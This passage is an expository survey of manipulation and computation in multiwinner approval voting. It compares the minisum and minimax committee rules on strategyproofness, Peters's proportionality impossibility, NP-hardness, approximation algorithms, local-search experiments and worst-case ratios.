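The computational argument is weak for elections of ordinary size. Minimax is NP-hard, but this only describes how the work grows as elections get larger. In a footnote to the same argument, Brams and colleagues say that computers can find exact minimax outcomes for 30 or more candidates. They did so for the Game Theory Society's 24 candidates, as did LeGrand, Markakis and Mehta (2006) in *Fixed-size Minimax for Committee Elections*. With 12 seats there are about 2.7 million possible councils. A manipulator who knows the other ballots can calculate once how far each council is from the other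 voters, and then needs only one more distance per council to test each lie. She can use the strategy of LeGrand and colleagues to pick out promising ballots instead of trying all 16.8 million. *Approval voting problem under the k-centrum criterion* (Ponce, Puerto and colleagues, 2020) also formulates minimax as a mixed integer linear program, which general-purpose software can solve.

A more basic problem with relying on computational difficulty to prevent manipulation is that an organisation using minimax has to compute the outcome itself. If the election is small enough for that, a voter with the same information can usually test at least a few false ballots. LeGrand and colleagues leave open whether some rule could be easy to run but NP-hard to manipulate.

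The information argument is stronger. In the examples above, the manipulator has to know which committees are nearly tied and which voters are farthest from them. A wrong guess can leave her worse off. If she pads her ballot with unpopular candidates, one of them may win, since minimax can elect even the least popular candidate, as the weighted rule does with the Game Theory Society's ballots. Brams and colleagues also cite their recalculation without the voter who approved everyone, but that recalculation does not test whether any of the 161 voters could have gained from a different ballot.

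Two later experiments measured how often a profitable lie exists. Barrot, Lang and Yokoo (2017), in *Manipulation of Hamming-based Approval Voting for Multiple Referenda and Committee Elections*, simulated elections with 25 voters, three to five candidates and no limit on committee size. They generated 10,000 elections in which every voter approves each candidate with probability one half, and another 10,000 in which the electorate consists of two large camps and a group of undecided voters. They then checked by brute force whether any voter who knew all the other ballots could gain by lying. No voter could gain under minisum, but in almost every election some voter could gain under minimax or a rule close to it.

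In their 2018 experiments, Lackner and Skowron ran 1,000 random elections for each ballot length, each with 24 voters, eight candidates and four seats. They counted an election as open to manipulation if some voter could improve her chances in a lottery among the tied committees.

| Rule | Ballots of two candidates | Ballots of three candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Minisum | 0% | 0% |
| Proportional approval voting | 70.8% | 81.1% |
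| Minimax | 86.1% | 100% |
| Chamberlin–Courant | 95.4% | 100% |

Proportional approval voting gives each additional winner a voter approves less weight than the one before. The Chamberlin–Courant rule maximises the number of voters who approve at least one winner.

These percentages are high partly because very small gains count. With ballots of two candidates and four seats, a voter with no approved winner is at distance 6 from the committee, and any other voter is at distance 4 or less. The probability that a given committee includes at least one approved candidate for each of the 24 random voters is (22/28)^24, or about 0.3 percent. There are only 70 possible committees, so in more than three-quarters of elections none of them does this, and all 70 tie with a maximum distance of 6.

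Suppose all 70 committees would tie even without a particular voter's ballot. If she adds one more name to the two she approves, her reported distance from the five committees that contain none of the three names becomes 7. Those five drop out of the tie, and none of them included anyone she approves. Her chance of ending up with no approved winner falls from 15 in 70 to 10 in 65, or from about 21 to 15 percent. The gain is modest, but she can get it without knowing any other ballot in detail, as long as she expects a very large tie.

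The experiments therefore undermine the claim that minimax is almost as safe from manipulation as minisum, but they do not show that manipulation would be common in real elections. Both experiments used artificial ballots and small electorates, and both counted an election as manipulable if even one voter could gain. Barrot and colleagues found that manipulation became less frequent as they increased the number of voters to 65, but they measured this for rules between minisum and minimax, not for minimax itself.

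### Voters who rank their approved candidates

The minisum results rest on the assumption that a voter considers all approved candidates equally good and all others equally bad. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, describes a voter who doesn't fit this assumption. She approves a, b and c but would rather have a alone on the committee than b and c together.

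Under minisum, this voter can gain by hiding some of her approvals. Suppose there are two seats, the other voters give a, b and c ten approvals each and d eleven, and ties go to b first, then c, d and a. If she reports {a, b, c}, all four candidates have eleven approvals, and b and c win. If she reports only {a}, then a and d have eleven and b and c have ten, so a and d win. Her Hamming distance from the committee rises from 1 to 3, because she approves of only one winner instead of two, but she prefers this committee because it includes a.

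Whether this counts as lying is debatable, because a voter who ranks the candidates has to choose a cut-off between approval and disapproval, and {a} is as honest a cut-off as {a, b, c}. Either way, she has to guess how others will vote before she can choose her best ballot, and strategyproofness is supposed to remove that need. Minisum does keep a weaker guarantee. No lie can preserve all of a voter's current approved winners and add another, because the proof for k seats shows that no lie can increase their number.

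Some assumption about preferences is necessary because of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If voters can rank the possible outcomes in any order, and a rule can produce at least three outcomes, the rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, which always chooses one fixed voter's favourite. Barrot and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply when preferences follow Hamming distance, since such preferences exclude most orders.

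If the committee size isn't fixed, minisum is also strategyproof under a weaker assumption, that voters have separable preferences. A voter's preferences are separable if adding a given candidate always makes a committee better for her or always makes it worse, whoever else is on it. Even if she cares far more about one candidate than another, she has no reason to drop a candidate she likes. Dropping one candidate can't help another, because each candidate's result depends only on that candidate's own approvals. The assumption still excludes a voter who wants a balance of men and women, since her view of a candidate depends on the rest of the committee.

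Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, identify every rule that is strategyproof for separable preferences and allows any set of candidates to win. Such a rule assigns each candidate a collection of winning coalitions, which are groups of voters whose approval is enough to elect her. A winning coalition must remain winning when more voters join it. If the rule must also treat all voters alike, each candidate has a quota of approvals to reach. Minisum without a size limit is the case in which every quota is a majority. A club that requires two-thirds support for each new member uses another rule from the same family.

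Fixing the number of seats removes almost all of these rules. With one seat, separable preferences allow a voter to rank the candidates in any order, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies when there are three or more candidates. Later work on constrained committees extended this to larger fixed sizes, showing that only dictatorships are strategyproof if every committee of the required size can win and there are at least three such committees. Minisum with k seats avoids this result only because Hamming preferences make a voter indifferent between committees with the same number of her approved candidates. Assuming Hamming preferences is therefore much more important for a council of 12 than for a club that can admit any number of members.

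### Strategyproofness and proportionality

Even when voters have Hamming preferences, strategyproofness limits how well a rule can represent minorities. If two voters approve {a, b, c}, a third approves {d}, and there are three seats, minisum elects {a, b, c}, so a third of the electorate has no representative. Peters proves that no strategyproof rule can reliably prevent such outcomes.

Peters shows that no rule that always chooses a single committee can meet weak forms of proportionality, strategyproofness and efficiency together if the number of seats k is at least 3, the number of voters n is a multiple of k, and there are more candidates than seats. His proportionality condition is very weak. It applies only when any two voters' ballots are either identical or have no candidate in common, as if each voter were supporting a party. In that case, a candidate must win a seat if at least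 n/k voters approve that candidate and nobody else. His strategyproofness condition rules out only lies in which a voter leaves approved candidates off her ballot, keeps every approved candidate who would have won anyway, and gains another. Weak efficiency requires that a candidate nobody approves never wins if there are enough approved candidates to fill the seats.

The core of the proof uses an election with three voters, three seats and four candidates. We write ab for the ballot {a, b} and list the ballots of voters 1, 2 and 3 in order. Suppose a rule meets the conditions.

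1. With ballots (ab, c, d), proportionality gives seats to c and d. The third seat must go to a or b. The two are interchangeable, so suppose the rule elects {a, c, d}.
2. Let voter 2 approve ac instead. By reporting c alone she can return to the first election and get both a and c. Strategyproofness therefore requires the rule to elect {a, c, d} here as well.
3. Now let voter 1 report b instead of ab. Proportionality gives seats to b and d. If a won the third seat, voter 1 in the previous election could have gained by dropping a, since she would have had both a and b. The rule must therefore elect {b, c, d}.

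Peters repeats these moves until he reaches the ballots (ab, c, ad), where the rule must elect {a, b, c}. Voter 3 approves a and d but gets only a. If she drops a from her ballot, the profile is the same as in the first election, where {a, c, d} wins, so she gets both. The rule is therefore not strategyproof, which contradicts the assumption.

Peters found the original version of this argument with a computer. He expressed the conditions as a formula in propositional logic, and a program that searches for solutions to such formulas found none. He then extracted a small contradictory part of the formula, simplified it by hand, and extended the result to larger elections. Readers can check every step themselves. The conference version had a gap in one of the extensions, which Peters repaired by adding weak efficiency as a condition.

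The condition that n is a multiple of k matters, at least in small elections, because without it the program finds rules that are both proportional and strategyproof. Peters knows of no simple description of these rules. He also proves the impossibility for every n ≥ k² under a slightly stronger form of proportionality, in which more than n/(k + 1) voters are enough to secure a seat. Lackner and Skowron report similar impossibility results for rules that may return several tied committees. These results use a form of Pareto efficiency instead of weak efficiency.

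Minisum is thus strategyproof but not proportional, and a trade-off between the two properties is unavoidable. Minimax is not strategyproof, and it also fails even Peters's weak form of proportionality. Suppose there are three seats, one voter approves only c, another approves only d, and a third approves six other candidates. A committee of three from the six is at distances 4, 4 and 3 from the voters' ballots. If c or d wins a seat, the third voter has at most two approved winners and is at distance 5 or more. Minimax therefore gives all three seats to the third voter's candidates, even though the other two voters each make up a third of the electorate.

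Peters's theorem shows that proportional rules can be manipulated, but not how much a manipulator has to know. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (Sinay and Gonen, 2026) examines how many other ballots a voter must see under proportional approval voting before she can safely leave an approved candidate off her own. Leaving the candidate off is safe if it might help her and cannot hurt her, whatever the unseen ballots contain.

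In an election with n voters and k seats, suppose a voter approves c and d and knows that n/k other voters, rounded up, approve only c. Those voters guarantee c a seat, so she can safely drop c from her ballot. Her ballot then counts fully towards d instead of half, which may be enough to elect d. Sinay and Gonen prove that a voter who knows fewer ballots than n/(k + 1), rounded down, never has an omission that is both safe and profitable. With 161 voters and 12 seats, such an omission can exist for a voter who knows 14 ballots, but not for one who knows 11 or fewer.

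Sinay and Gonen also propose a modified rule with a parameter d, which gives up some proportionality for more protection against manipulation. In the same election with d = 3, a voter who knows 27 ballots still has no safe omission, but a group must be three times as large to be sure of representation. Their analysis doesn't cover minimax, so their thresholds don't directly test the 2007 defence. They do show that a voter may need far less than complete information to manipulate a committee election safely.

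## How hard is the minimax committee to compute, and how close can fast algorithms come?

Finding a minimax committee is NP-hard, but a fast algorithm can always find a committee whose largest distance is at most twice the optimum, and slower polynomial-time algorithms can come as close to the optimum as we like. These guarantees matter less for an election the size of the Game Theory Society's, because exact search is feasible and simple heuristics do very well.

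### Closest String and NP-hardness

If the committee may have any size, finding the minimax committee means finding a string of 0s and 1s whose largest Hamming distance to a given list of strings is as small as possible. Computer scientists call this problem Closest String and studied it before anyone proposed minimax as a voting rule. Biologists use a version with the four letters of DNA, for example to design a short piece of DNA that will attach to many related genes. Frances and Litman proved in 1997 that Closest String is NP-hard even for strings of 0s and 1s.

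LeGrand and colleagues extend this result to committees of fixed size. If a fast algorithm could find the minimax committee for any given number of seats, we could run it for every number from 0 to m and keep the best result. That would solve Closest String, so the problem with k seats is NP-hard too.

*On the Parameterized Complexity of Minimax Approval Voting* (Misra, Nabeel and Singh, 2015) gives a more direct proof of hardness, using elections in which every voter approves the same number of candidates, l. A voter who approves none of the k committee members is at distance l + k from the committee, and a voter who approves at least one is at distance l + k − 2 or less. The largest distance is therefore below l + k exactly when every voter approves at least one member. Deciding whether any committee of k candidates achieves this is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard even if every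 voter approves only two candidates.

This proof shows that it is hard to tell an optimum of l + k − 2 from an optimum of l + k. In a large election these two numbers are almost the same in relative terms, so the proof doesn't rule out good approximations.

The minimax committee is easy to compute when k is small, because a computer can try every committee. With three seats and 100 candidates, there are only 161,700. But the number of committees grows roughly as m^k, and Misra and colleagues give strong evidence that the exponent of m must depend on k in any algorithm's running time. Elections with few voters are also easy, however many candidates there are. Candidates with exactly the same supporters are interchangeable, so four voters can produce at most 16 types of candidate, and an algorithm only has to decide how many of each type to elect.

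### Exact algorithms for small distances

Another way to limit the search is to assume that some committee is close to every voter. Misra and colleagues give an algorithm that looks for a committee within distance d of every ballot. To find the minimax committee, we run it for d = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it succeeds.

The algorithm starts with a k-completion of some voter's ballot, adding or removing candidates until exactly k remain. If a ballot P is farther than d from the current committee K, the algorithm tries every way of replacing one winner whom P does not approve with one loser whom P approves. It then continues from each resulting committee in the same way.

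If some committee K* is within distance d of every ballot, at least one of these swaps brings K closer to K*. K* is closer to P than K is, and the two committees have the same size, so K* contains more of the candidates P approves and fewer of the others. It must therefore include some approved loser and exclude some unapproved winner. Swapping those two reduces the distance between K and K* by 2.

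The starting committee is at most 2d from K*, because both are within d of the ballot the starting committee came from. The search therefore needs at most d correct swaps. Each step has on the order of d² possible swaps, so the running time is of order d^(2d), multiplied by a polynomial in n and m. Misra and colleagues originally claimed d^d, because they took the starting committee to be within d of K*. *Approximation and Parameterized Complexity of Minimax Approval Voting* (Cygan, Kowalik and colleagues, 2018) reports the error and gives the corrected bound.

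This is very useful when d is small. With 1,000 candidates and 10 seats, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible committees. If d is 4, the formula gives 4^8, or about 65,000, and the search is still far smaller than checking every committee once the factors the formula leaves out are included. It doesn't help in the Game Theory Society election, where the optimum is 14, because 14^28 is about 10^32 and there are only 2.7 million possible councils.

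Cygan and colleagues also showed that no algorithm can do much better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether N true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every condition in a list. An example of a condition is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying all assignments takes about 2^N steps. The hypothesis states that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cN), even if we ignore polynomial factors.

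The term d^(2d) equals 2^(2d log d), with the logarithm to base 2. Cygan and colleagues proved that, under the hypothesis, no algorithm for minimax has an exponent that grows more slowly than d log d, which rules out running times such as 4^d or 100^d.

Their proof turns a puzzle about networks into an election. The puzzle has a grid of points with k rows and k columns, and lines join some pairs of points. We must choose one point from each row so that every two chosen points are joined. There are k^k ways to choose, and Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh had shown that the hypothesis rules out any much faster method. In the election there are k seats. Each point is a candidate, and there are also 2k − 2 dummy candidates. Every ballot contains 2k − 2 names and belongs to one of two groups:

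- **Row ballots.** Each approves all k points in one row and k − 2 dummies. There is one such ballot for every row and every choice of k − 2 dummies. If a committee has nobody from some row, at least k − 2 dummies also lose, so the ballot with that row and those dummies has no winner.
- **Pair ballots.** For each two points in different rows that no line joins, one ballot approves everyone else in those two rows. If a committee has one point from each row, this ballot has no winner exactly when the committee includes both of the unjoined points.

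A committee thus solves the puzzle exactly when every ballot includes at least one of its members. A ballot that includes none is at distance 3k − 2 from the committee, and any other ballot is at distance 3k − 4 or less. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some committee is within distance d = 3k − 3 of every ballot. Since d is about 3k, a much faster algorithm for minimax would also solve the puzzle too quickly.

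The hypothesis turned out to be false. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced independent refutations by their models on October 26, 2026. OpenAI has published its proof, along with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs (*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, Popular AI, 2026). The theorem of Cygan and colleagues is still correct as a conditional statement, but it no longer rules out a faster algorithm because its condition is false.

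The refutation does not automatically give a faster minimax algorithm. Encoding an election as a 3-SAT problem can take far more than d variables, so a speedup for 3-SAT need not give a speedup in terms of d. The refutation has no practical effect on 3-SAT either because, according to Voss, Anthropic's algorithm beats exhaustive search only for problems with more than 10^10000 variables. Minimax remains NP-hard, since that result does not depend on the hypothesis.

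The refutation reopens a question about the size limit. For elections without a size limit, *An Optimal Algorithm for Binary Closest String* (Fischer and Habib, 2026) gives a randomized algorithm that runs in time of order 4^d, improving on a series of earlier results, the last of which took time of order 5^d. The algorithm starts from any ballot and repeatedly finds the ballot farthest from the current string. If that distance is more than d, it picks at random one candidate on whom the two differ and changes the string to match the ballot. When the string is i changes away from a solution, the next change brings it closer with probability at least i/(2d), or at least one half if i is more than d. The last few corrections are therefore the hardest, and the expected number of steps is at most 4^d · m².

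For d = 4, this bound has a factor of 256 instead of 65,000. With k seats, an algorithm must add one candidate whenever it removes another, and both choices have to be right. The lower bound of Cygan and colleagues seemed to show that this makes the problem fundamentally harder. Without the hypothesis, a running time such as 4^d might be possible with k seats too. Fischer and Habib's claim that 4^d is optimal is also unsupported now, because it relied on a stronger version of the same hypothesis.

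### Ratio 3 from a single ballot

LeGrand and colleagues gave the first approximation algorithm for minimax with k seats. It picks any voter j and elects a k-completion K of her ballot, without using the other ballots.

This has an approximation ratio of at most 3. The proof uses the triangle inequality, which says that going from one string to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Let K* be a minimax committee. For any voter i, applying the inequality twice gives

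d(P_i, K) ≤ d(P_i, P_j) + d(P_j, K) ≤ d(P_i, K*) + d(K*, P_j) + d(P_j, K)

The first two terms on the right are each at most OPT, because K* is within OPT of every voter's ballot. The third is also at most OPT, because no committee of size k, including K*, is closer to voter j's ballot than K is. The total is therefore at most 3 · OPT.

If voter j approves exactly k candidates, then K is her ballot and the third term is zero, so the ratio is at most 2. The proof also works for other restrictions on the committee, such as departmental quotas, as long as we can quickly find the permitted committee nearest to a ballot.

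In the earlier election with ballots {a, b, e}, {a, b}, {a, b, c, d} and {c, d, e} and two seats, completing voter 2's ballot gives {a, b}, whose largest distance from any ballot is 5. Completing voter 3's ballot can give {a, c}, which is optimal with a largest distance of 3, or {a, b} again. The proof leaves open which two of voter 3's four candidates to keep. A careful choice lowers the guaranteed ratio slightly, to 3 − 2/(k + 1).

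Letting one voter decide the election can work even for a rule meant to look after everyone, because the optimum limits how much voters can differ. If some committee is within OPT of every voter, then no two voters are more than 2 · OPT apart, so a committee's distance from any other voter is at most 2 · OPT more than its distance from the chosen one.

### Ratio 2 from a linear program

Caragiannis and colleagues improved the ratio to 2 with an algorithm that uses every ballot. They write the election as an optimization problem with a variable x_c for each candidate c, equal to 1 if she wins and 0 if she loses, and a variable q for the largest distance:

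minimize q

subject to q ≥ |P_i| + k − 2 Σ_{c in P_i} x_c for every voter i, and Σ_{all c} x_c = k

The first condition is the distance identity, since the sum over P_i counts voter i's approved winners. Solving this exactly is as hard as finding a minimax committee. If each x_c can be any number from 0 to 1, as if a candidate could hold part of a seat, the problem becomes a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. Let q* be its optimum. Every actual committee is also a feasible solution of the linear program, so q* is at most OPT.

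The algorithm solves the linear program and elects the k candidates with the largest values of x_c. Ties can go either way.

#### Why the ratio is at most 2

Caragiannis and colleagues prove the bound with a chain of inequalities, but a pairing argument conveys the intuition. A voter's fractional distance is the sum of 1 − x_c over the candidates she approves plus the sum of x_c over all others. This total equals the right-hand side of her condition in the linear program, so it is at most q*.

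Suppose first that she approves exactly k candidates. After rounding, the number of approved candidates who lose equals the number of unapproved candidates who win, so we can pair them. The winner in each pair has at least as large a value as the loser, because the algorithm elects the candidates with the largest values. Each pair therefore contributes (1 − x_loser) + x_winner ≥ 1 to the fractional distance and 2 to the final distance. The final distance is thus at most twice the fractional distance, which is at most q*, so it is at most 2q*.

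Now suppose she approves p > k candidates. Then p − k approved losers are unmatched. If no approved loser has a value above 1/2, each unmatched one adds at least 1/2 to the fractional distance and 1 to the final distance, so the factor of 2 still holds.

If some approved loser has a value above 1/2, then every winner does too. The k − y unapproved winners therefore have a total value of at least (k − y)/2 in the linear program, which leaves at most (k + y)/2 for the voter's approved candidates. Her fractional distance is then at least p + k − (k + y) = p − y. The final distance is (p − y) + (k − y), which is less than twice p − y because p is greater than k. A similar argument covers voters who approve fewer than k candidates.

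#### The running example

In the four-voter election, the optimum of the linear program is 8/3. Adding the conditions for voters 1, 3 and 4 shows that it cannot be lower. Their ballots have 3, 4 and 3 names, and each of the five candidates appears on exactly two of them, so the sum is 3q ≥ 10 + 6 − 2 · (2 · 2) = 8.

The value 8/3 is reached when x_a + x_b = 5/6, x_c + x_d = 5/6 and x_e = 1/3. The fractional distances of the four voters are then 8/3, 7/3, 8/3 and 8/3. How a and b divide their 5/6 makes no difference to any voter, because the same people approve both, and the same is true of c and d. The linear program therefore has many optimal solutions, and the winners depend on which one the software returns:

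| x_a | x_b | x_c | x_d | x_e | Committee after rounding | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | 0 | 5/6 | 0 | 1/3 | {a, c} | 3 |
| 5/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/3 | Any two of a, b, c and d | 3 or 5 |

Candidate e never wins, and the bad result, {a, b} or {c, d}, can occur only when a, b, c and d all tie at 5/12. Even then, the largest distance is 5, which is within the guarantee of 2 × 8/3, or about 5.3.

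The linear program also gives a lower bound on the largest distance of any committee. Its optimum here is 8/3, and distances are whole numbers, so no committee can have a largest distance below 3. Since {a, c} has a largest distance of 3, it is optimal, and there is no need to check the other nine committees.

#### Why this program cannot give a better ratio

A better rounding method would not lower the guarantee below 2. Caragiannis and colleagues describe an election with 2k candidates in which every set of k candidates is one voter's ballot. Whichever k candidates win, some voter approves exactly the k losers and is at distance 2k. But if every x_c is 1/2, every voter's fractional distance is only k. The true optimum is therefore twice the linear program's optimum, and this ratio is called the integrality gap.

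With k = 2, for example, there are four candidates and six voters, OPT is 4, and q* is 2. All committees tie, so whichever one the algorithm returns is optimal, but q* is too low to prove it. A better guarantee needs a better lower bound on OPT or a different method.

### Coming within 1 + ε of the optimum

*PTAS for Minimax Approval Voting* (Byrka and Sornat, 2014) gives a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) for the problem. For every ε > 0, a PTAS includes a polynomial-time algorithm with approximation ratio 1 + ε. The paper adapts Li, Ma and Wang's earlier PTAS for Closest String to committees with exactly k members.

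The scheme relies on the fact that a few well-chosen ballots reveal most of what we need to know about the optimal committee K*. It works as follows:

1. **Choose R ballots**, where R is 6/ε rounded up. Call a candidate agreed if all R ballots approve her or none does, and disputed otherwise.
2. **Follow the ballots on the agreed candidates.** Provisionally elect those whom all R ballots approve and reject those whom none approves.
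3. **Guess how many agreed candidates K\* elects.** Add or remove agreed candidates until the number of provisional winners matches the guess.
4. **Fill the remaining seats from the disputed candidates.** Solve a linear program for them that takes account of all n ballots, with the agreed candidates already settled. Then elect each disputed candidate at random with probability x_c, and add or remove a few to get the right number.
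5. **Repeat** for every set of R ballots and every possible guess, and keep the best committee.

The proof must show that at least one set of R ballots gives a good result. For any set of ballots, we count as mistakes the agreed candidates on whom the ballots contradict K*. With a single ballot, every candidate is agreed and there are at most OPT mistakes. Adding a ballot never increases the number, because it can only turn agreed candidates into disputed ones. Suppose we add ballots one at a time, each time choosing the one that removes the most mistakes. Since there are at most OPT mistakes to remove, at least one of the first R additions removes no more than OPT/R of them. The set just before that addition is stable, meaning that no other ballot would remove more than OPT/R of its mistakes. Byrka and Sornat show that a stable set with fewer than R ballots stays stable if we add arbitrary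 ballots to bring it up to R.

A stable set can still make many mistakes, but they add little to any voter's distance from the committee. Among the agreed candidates on whom the set is wrong, a voter outside the set agrees with K* on at most OPT/R, since those are the mistakes her ballot would remove. On the rest she agrees with the set, so each mistake brings the committee closer to her. Following the set on the agreed candidates therefore adds at most OPT/R to any voter's distance. Correcting the number of winners in step 3 adds at most the same amount again, so with R = 6/ε the total increase is at most (ε/3) · OPT.

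The random choices in step 4 work because of the law of large numbers. Each of the R ballots differs from K* on at most OPT candidates, so at most R · OPT candidates are disputed. If many candidates are disputed, OPT must also be large, and the random errors mostly cancel out and are small compared with OPT. If few candidates are disputed, or few seats are left to fill, the algorithm tries every possibility instead. Byrka and Sornat note that standard techniques can replace the random choices with deterministic ones.

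The stable sets cannot be identified without K*, which is unknown, so the algorithm has to try every set, and this makes its running time high. For a fixed ε, the running time is polynomial in n and m, but the exponent of n grows as 1/ε³ and the exponent of m as 1/ε⁴. In the Game Theory Society election, with 161 voters, even a guarantee of 1.5 requires R = 12, and there are about 4 × 10^17 ways to choose 12 ballots.

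Cygan and colleagues avoid choosing sets of ballots by treating large and small optima differently:

- **If OPT is at least 122 ln n / ε²**, they solve a single linear program for all candidates, elect each one at random with probability x_c, and then correct the size of the committee. OPT is so large that the random errors are unlikely to matter.
- **If OPT is smaller**, they search by random swaps. They start from a k-completion, and whenever a ballot is farther than (1 + ε)d away, they swap a random unapproved winner for a random approved loser. Each swap moves towards K* with probability at least (ε/3)². They make up to d swaps and repeat the whole search up to (3/ε)^(2d) times.

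The combined algorithm can be made to succeed with any probability below 1. Its running time is polynomial in m with an exponent that does not depend on ε, while the exponent of n grows only as (1/ε²) log(1/ε). This almost matches the best scheme for Closest String, so the limit on committee size adds little to the running time.

It is a large theoretical improvement, but Cygan and colleagues say it is far from practical. With 161 voters and ε = 0.5, the simple method applies only if OPT is at least about 2,480. They suggest that further engineering could turn their ideas into useful software.

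### Worst cases and ordinary elections

LeGrand and colleagues tested a more practical approach, local search. Their method starts from some committee and checks every committee it can reach by swapping a few winners for the same number of losers. It moves to the one whose largest distance from any ballot is smallest, breaking ties at random, and stops after m rounds without progress. They tried four starting points and allowed either one swap or up to two swaps at a time.

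They simulated 5,000 elections for each of six settings. In some settings, each voter approved each candidate with probability one half. In others, 40 percent of the voters belonged to one camp, 40 percent to another, and the rest voted at random. The table gives the average ratio of the largest distance to the optimum for three of these settings, each with 20 candidates and ten seats, and for the Game Theory Society election.

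| Method | 50 random voters | 200 random voters | 50 voters, two camps | Game Theory Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local search from minisum, up to two swaps | 1.0004 | 1.0129 | 1.0004 | 1.0000 |
| Local search from minisum, one swap | 1.0058 | 1.0320 | 1.0083 | 1.0012 |
| Minisum | 1.1650 | 1.1521 | 1.2119 | 1.2143 |
| k-completion of one ballot | 1.2477 | 1.1871 | 1.3121 | 1.3571 |
| Worst possible committee | 1.6746 | 1.4895 | 1.8509 | 1.7143 |

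Local search with two swaps performs very well. LeGrand and colleagues measured an average error as low as 0.05 percent, and the search found an optimal council for the Game Theory Society in all 5,000 runs. But a low average error can make misses look rarer than they are. With 200 random voters, the largest ratio was 1.0769, or 14/13, which is a miss by a distance of 1. The average ratio of 1.0129 therefore implies a miss in about one election in six.

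In the last row of the table, even the worst possible committee has an average ratio below 2, because no distance can exceed the number of candidates. For the Game Theory Society, with 24 candidates and an optimum of 14, every council has a ratio of at most 24/14, or 1.71, so a guarantee of 2 or 3 rules out no council. Such guarantees are informative only when OPT is small compared with m, which requires voters to agree about most candidates.

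Local search's good average results do not guarantee good results in the worst case. Caragiannis and colleagues announced a lower bound very close to 3 on the approximation ratio of a broad class of local-search algorithms, including the ones LeGrand and colleagues tested, but left the details to a later version of their paper.

A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck. Suppose there are ten seats, and the search starts from ten candidates whom nobody approves. Ten other candidates would make a good committee. Each of the ten voters approves nine of these good candidates, leaving out a different one, and also approves 12 candidates whom no other voter approves. Every voter therefore approves 21 candidates and is at distance 31 from the starting committee, but at distance 10 + 21 − 18 = 13 from the good one.

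No single swap lowers the maximum distance. Electing one of the good candidates leaves the voter who does not approve her at distance 31, and electing anyone else helps at most one voter. The search therefore stops at a ratio of at least 31/13, or about 2.4. With k seats and k voters, the same construction gives (3k + 1)/(k + 3), which approaches 3 as k grows. The version that LeGrand and colleagues tested would not stop here, because it also makes swaps that leave the maximum unchanged, and a second swap can then lower it.

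If the search starts from a k-completion, its result keeps the starting point's ratio of 3, because the search never accepts a higher maximum. The result is usually far better than that. For Closest String in biology, *A Three-Stage Algorithm for the Closest String Problem* (2024) similarly notes that approximation algorithms with proven guarantees are fast but poor at finding near-optimal strings, and develops a heuristic instead.

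For a committee election of ordinary size, it makes more sense to compute the optimum exactly, by checking every committee or by integer programming, than to approximate it. If an election is too large for that, local search can find a committee and the linear program can bound how far it is from the optimum.

An exact answer also avoids a problem of legitimacy. Cygan and colleagues acknowledge that approximate and randomized algorithms are controversial in elections, since the result may not be optimal and a second run on the same ballots may elect different people. They find them easier to justify for frequent automated decisions, such as online scheduling. A deterministic approximation algorithm at least gives the same result every time, and it can serve as a voting rule in its own right. Similarly, in the early 1900s Sweden briefly used a step-by-step procedure that approximates proportional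 approval voting.

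## How badly does each rule do on the other's objective?

The largest distance between any ballot and the committee minisum chooses is always less than three times the smallest possible. Minimax can do far worse on the sum of distances, exceeding the minimum by a factor proportional to the number of voters. Both rules do much better on ordinary ballots than in these worst cases.

### Minisum and the largest distance

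Caragiannis and colleagues prove that any rule that always elects a Pareto-efficient committee has an approximation ratio of at most 3 − 2/(k + 1) for the minimax objective, where k is the number of seats. This includes minisum, which is always efficient because it minimizes the sum of distances. The bound is 2 for one seat, 7/3 for two and about 2.85 for twelve, and it approaches 3 as k grows.

To prove this, let O be a minimax committee, so every voter is within distance OPT of O. Let K be the efficient committee that the rule elects. If K is also a minimax committee, the ratio is 1, so suppose it is not. We need to bound the distance between K and an arbitrary voter i.

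**If OPT is at least k + 1**, we can compare K with O directly. Two committees of size k differ on at most 2k candidates, so the triangle inequality gives

d(P_i, K) ≤ d(P_i, O) + d(O, K) ≤ OPT + 2k

Dividing by OPT gives a ratio of at most 1 + 2k/OPT. Since OPT is at least k + 1, this is at most 1 + 2k/(k + 1), which equals 3 − 2/(k + 1). The argument for this case doesn't use efficiency, so when OPT is this large, any committee meets the bound, even one whose members nobody approves.

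**If OPT is at most k**, some voter j must be strictly closer to K than to O. Otherwise O would be at least as close as K to every voter and strictly closer to the voter farthest from K, which would contradict K's efficiency.

Parity now improves the bound. Voter j's distances from K and O are both even or both odd, so she is closer to K by at least 2, and her distance from K is at most OPT − 2. Applying the triangle inequality twice gives

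d(P_i, K) ≤ d(P_i, O) + d(O, P_j) + d(P_j, K) ≤ OPT + OPT + (OPT − 2)

The ratio is therefore at most 3 − 2/OPT. Since OPT is at most k, this is below 3 − 2/(k + 1).

The second case resembles the proof that a k-completion has a ratio of at most 3, where j was the voter whose ballot the algorithm completed. Efficiency guarantees that such a voter exists, so an efficient rule doesn't have to pick one. The proof also shows that a rule can reach the full bound only if OPT is k + 1 and the rule's committee shares no members with O.

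### An election that reaches the bound

Minisum does reach it in a small example with two seats and five voters, whose ballots are {a}, {a}, {b}, {b} and {c, d, e, f, g}. Candidates a and b have two approvals each and the others have one each, so minisum elects {a, b}. The table compares this committee with two others.

| Committee | Each {a} voter | Each {b} voter | {c, d, e, f, g} voter | Sum | Maximum |
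|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 1 | 1 | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| {a, c} | 1 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| {c, d} | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 3 |

The last voter approves five candidates and only two can win, so at least three of his candidates lose. OPT is therefore 3, and minisum's ratio is 7/3, which equals the bound for two seats.

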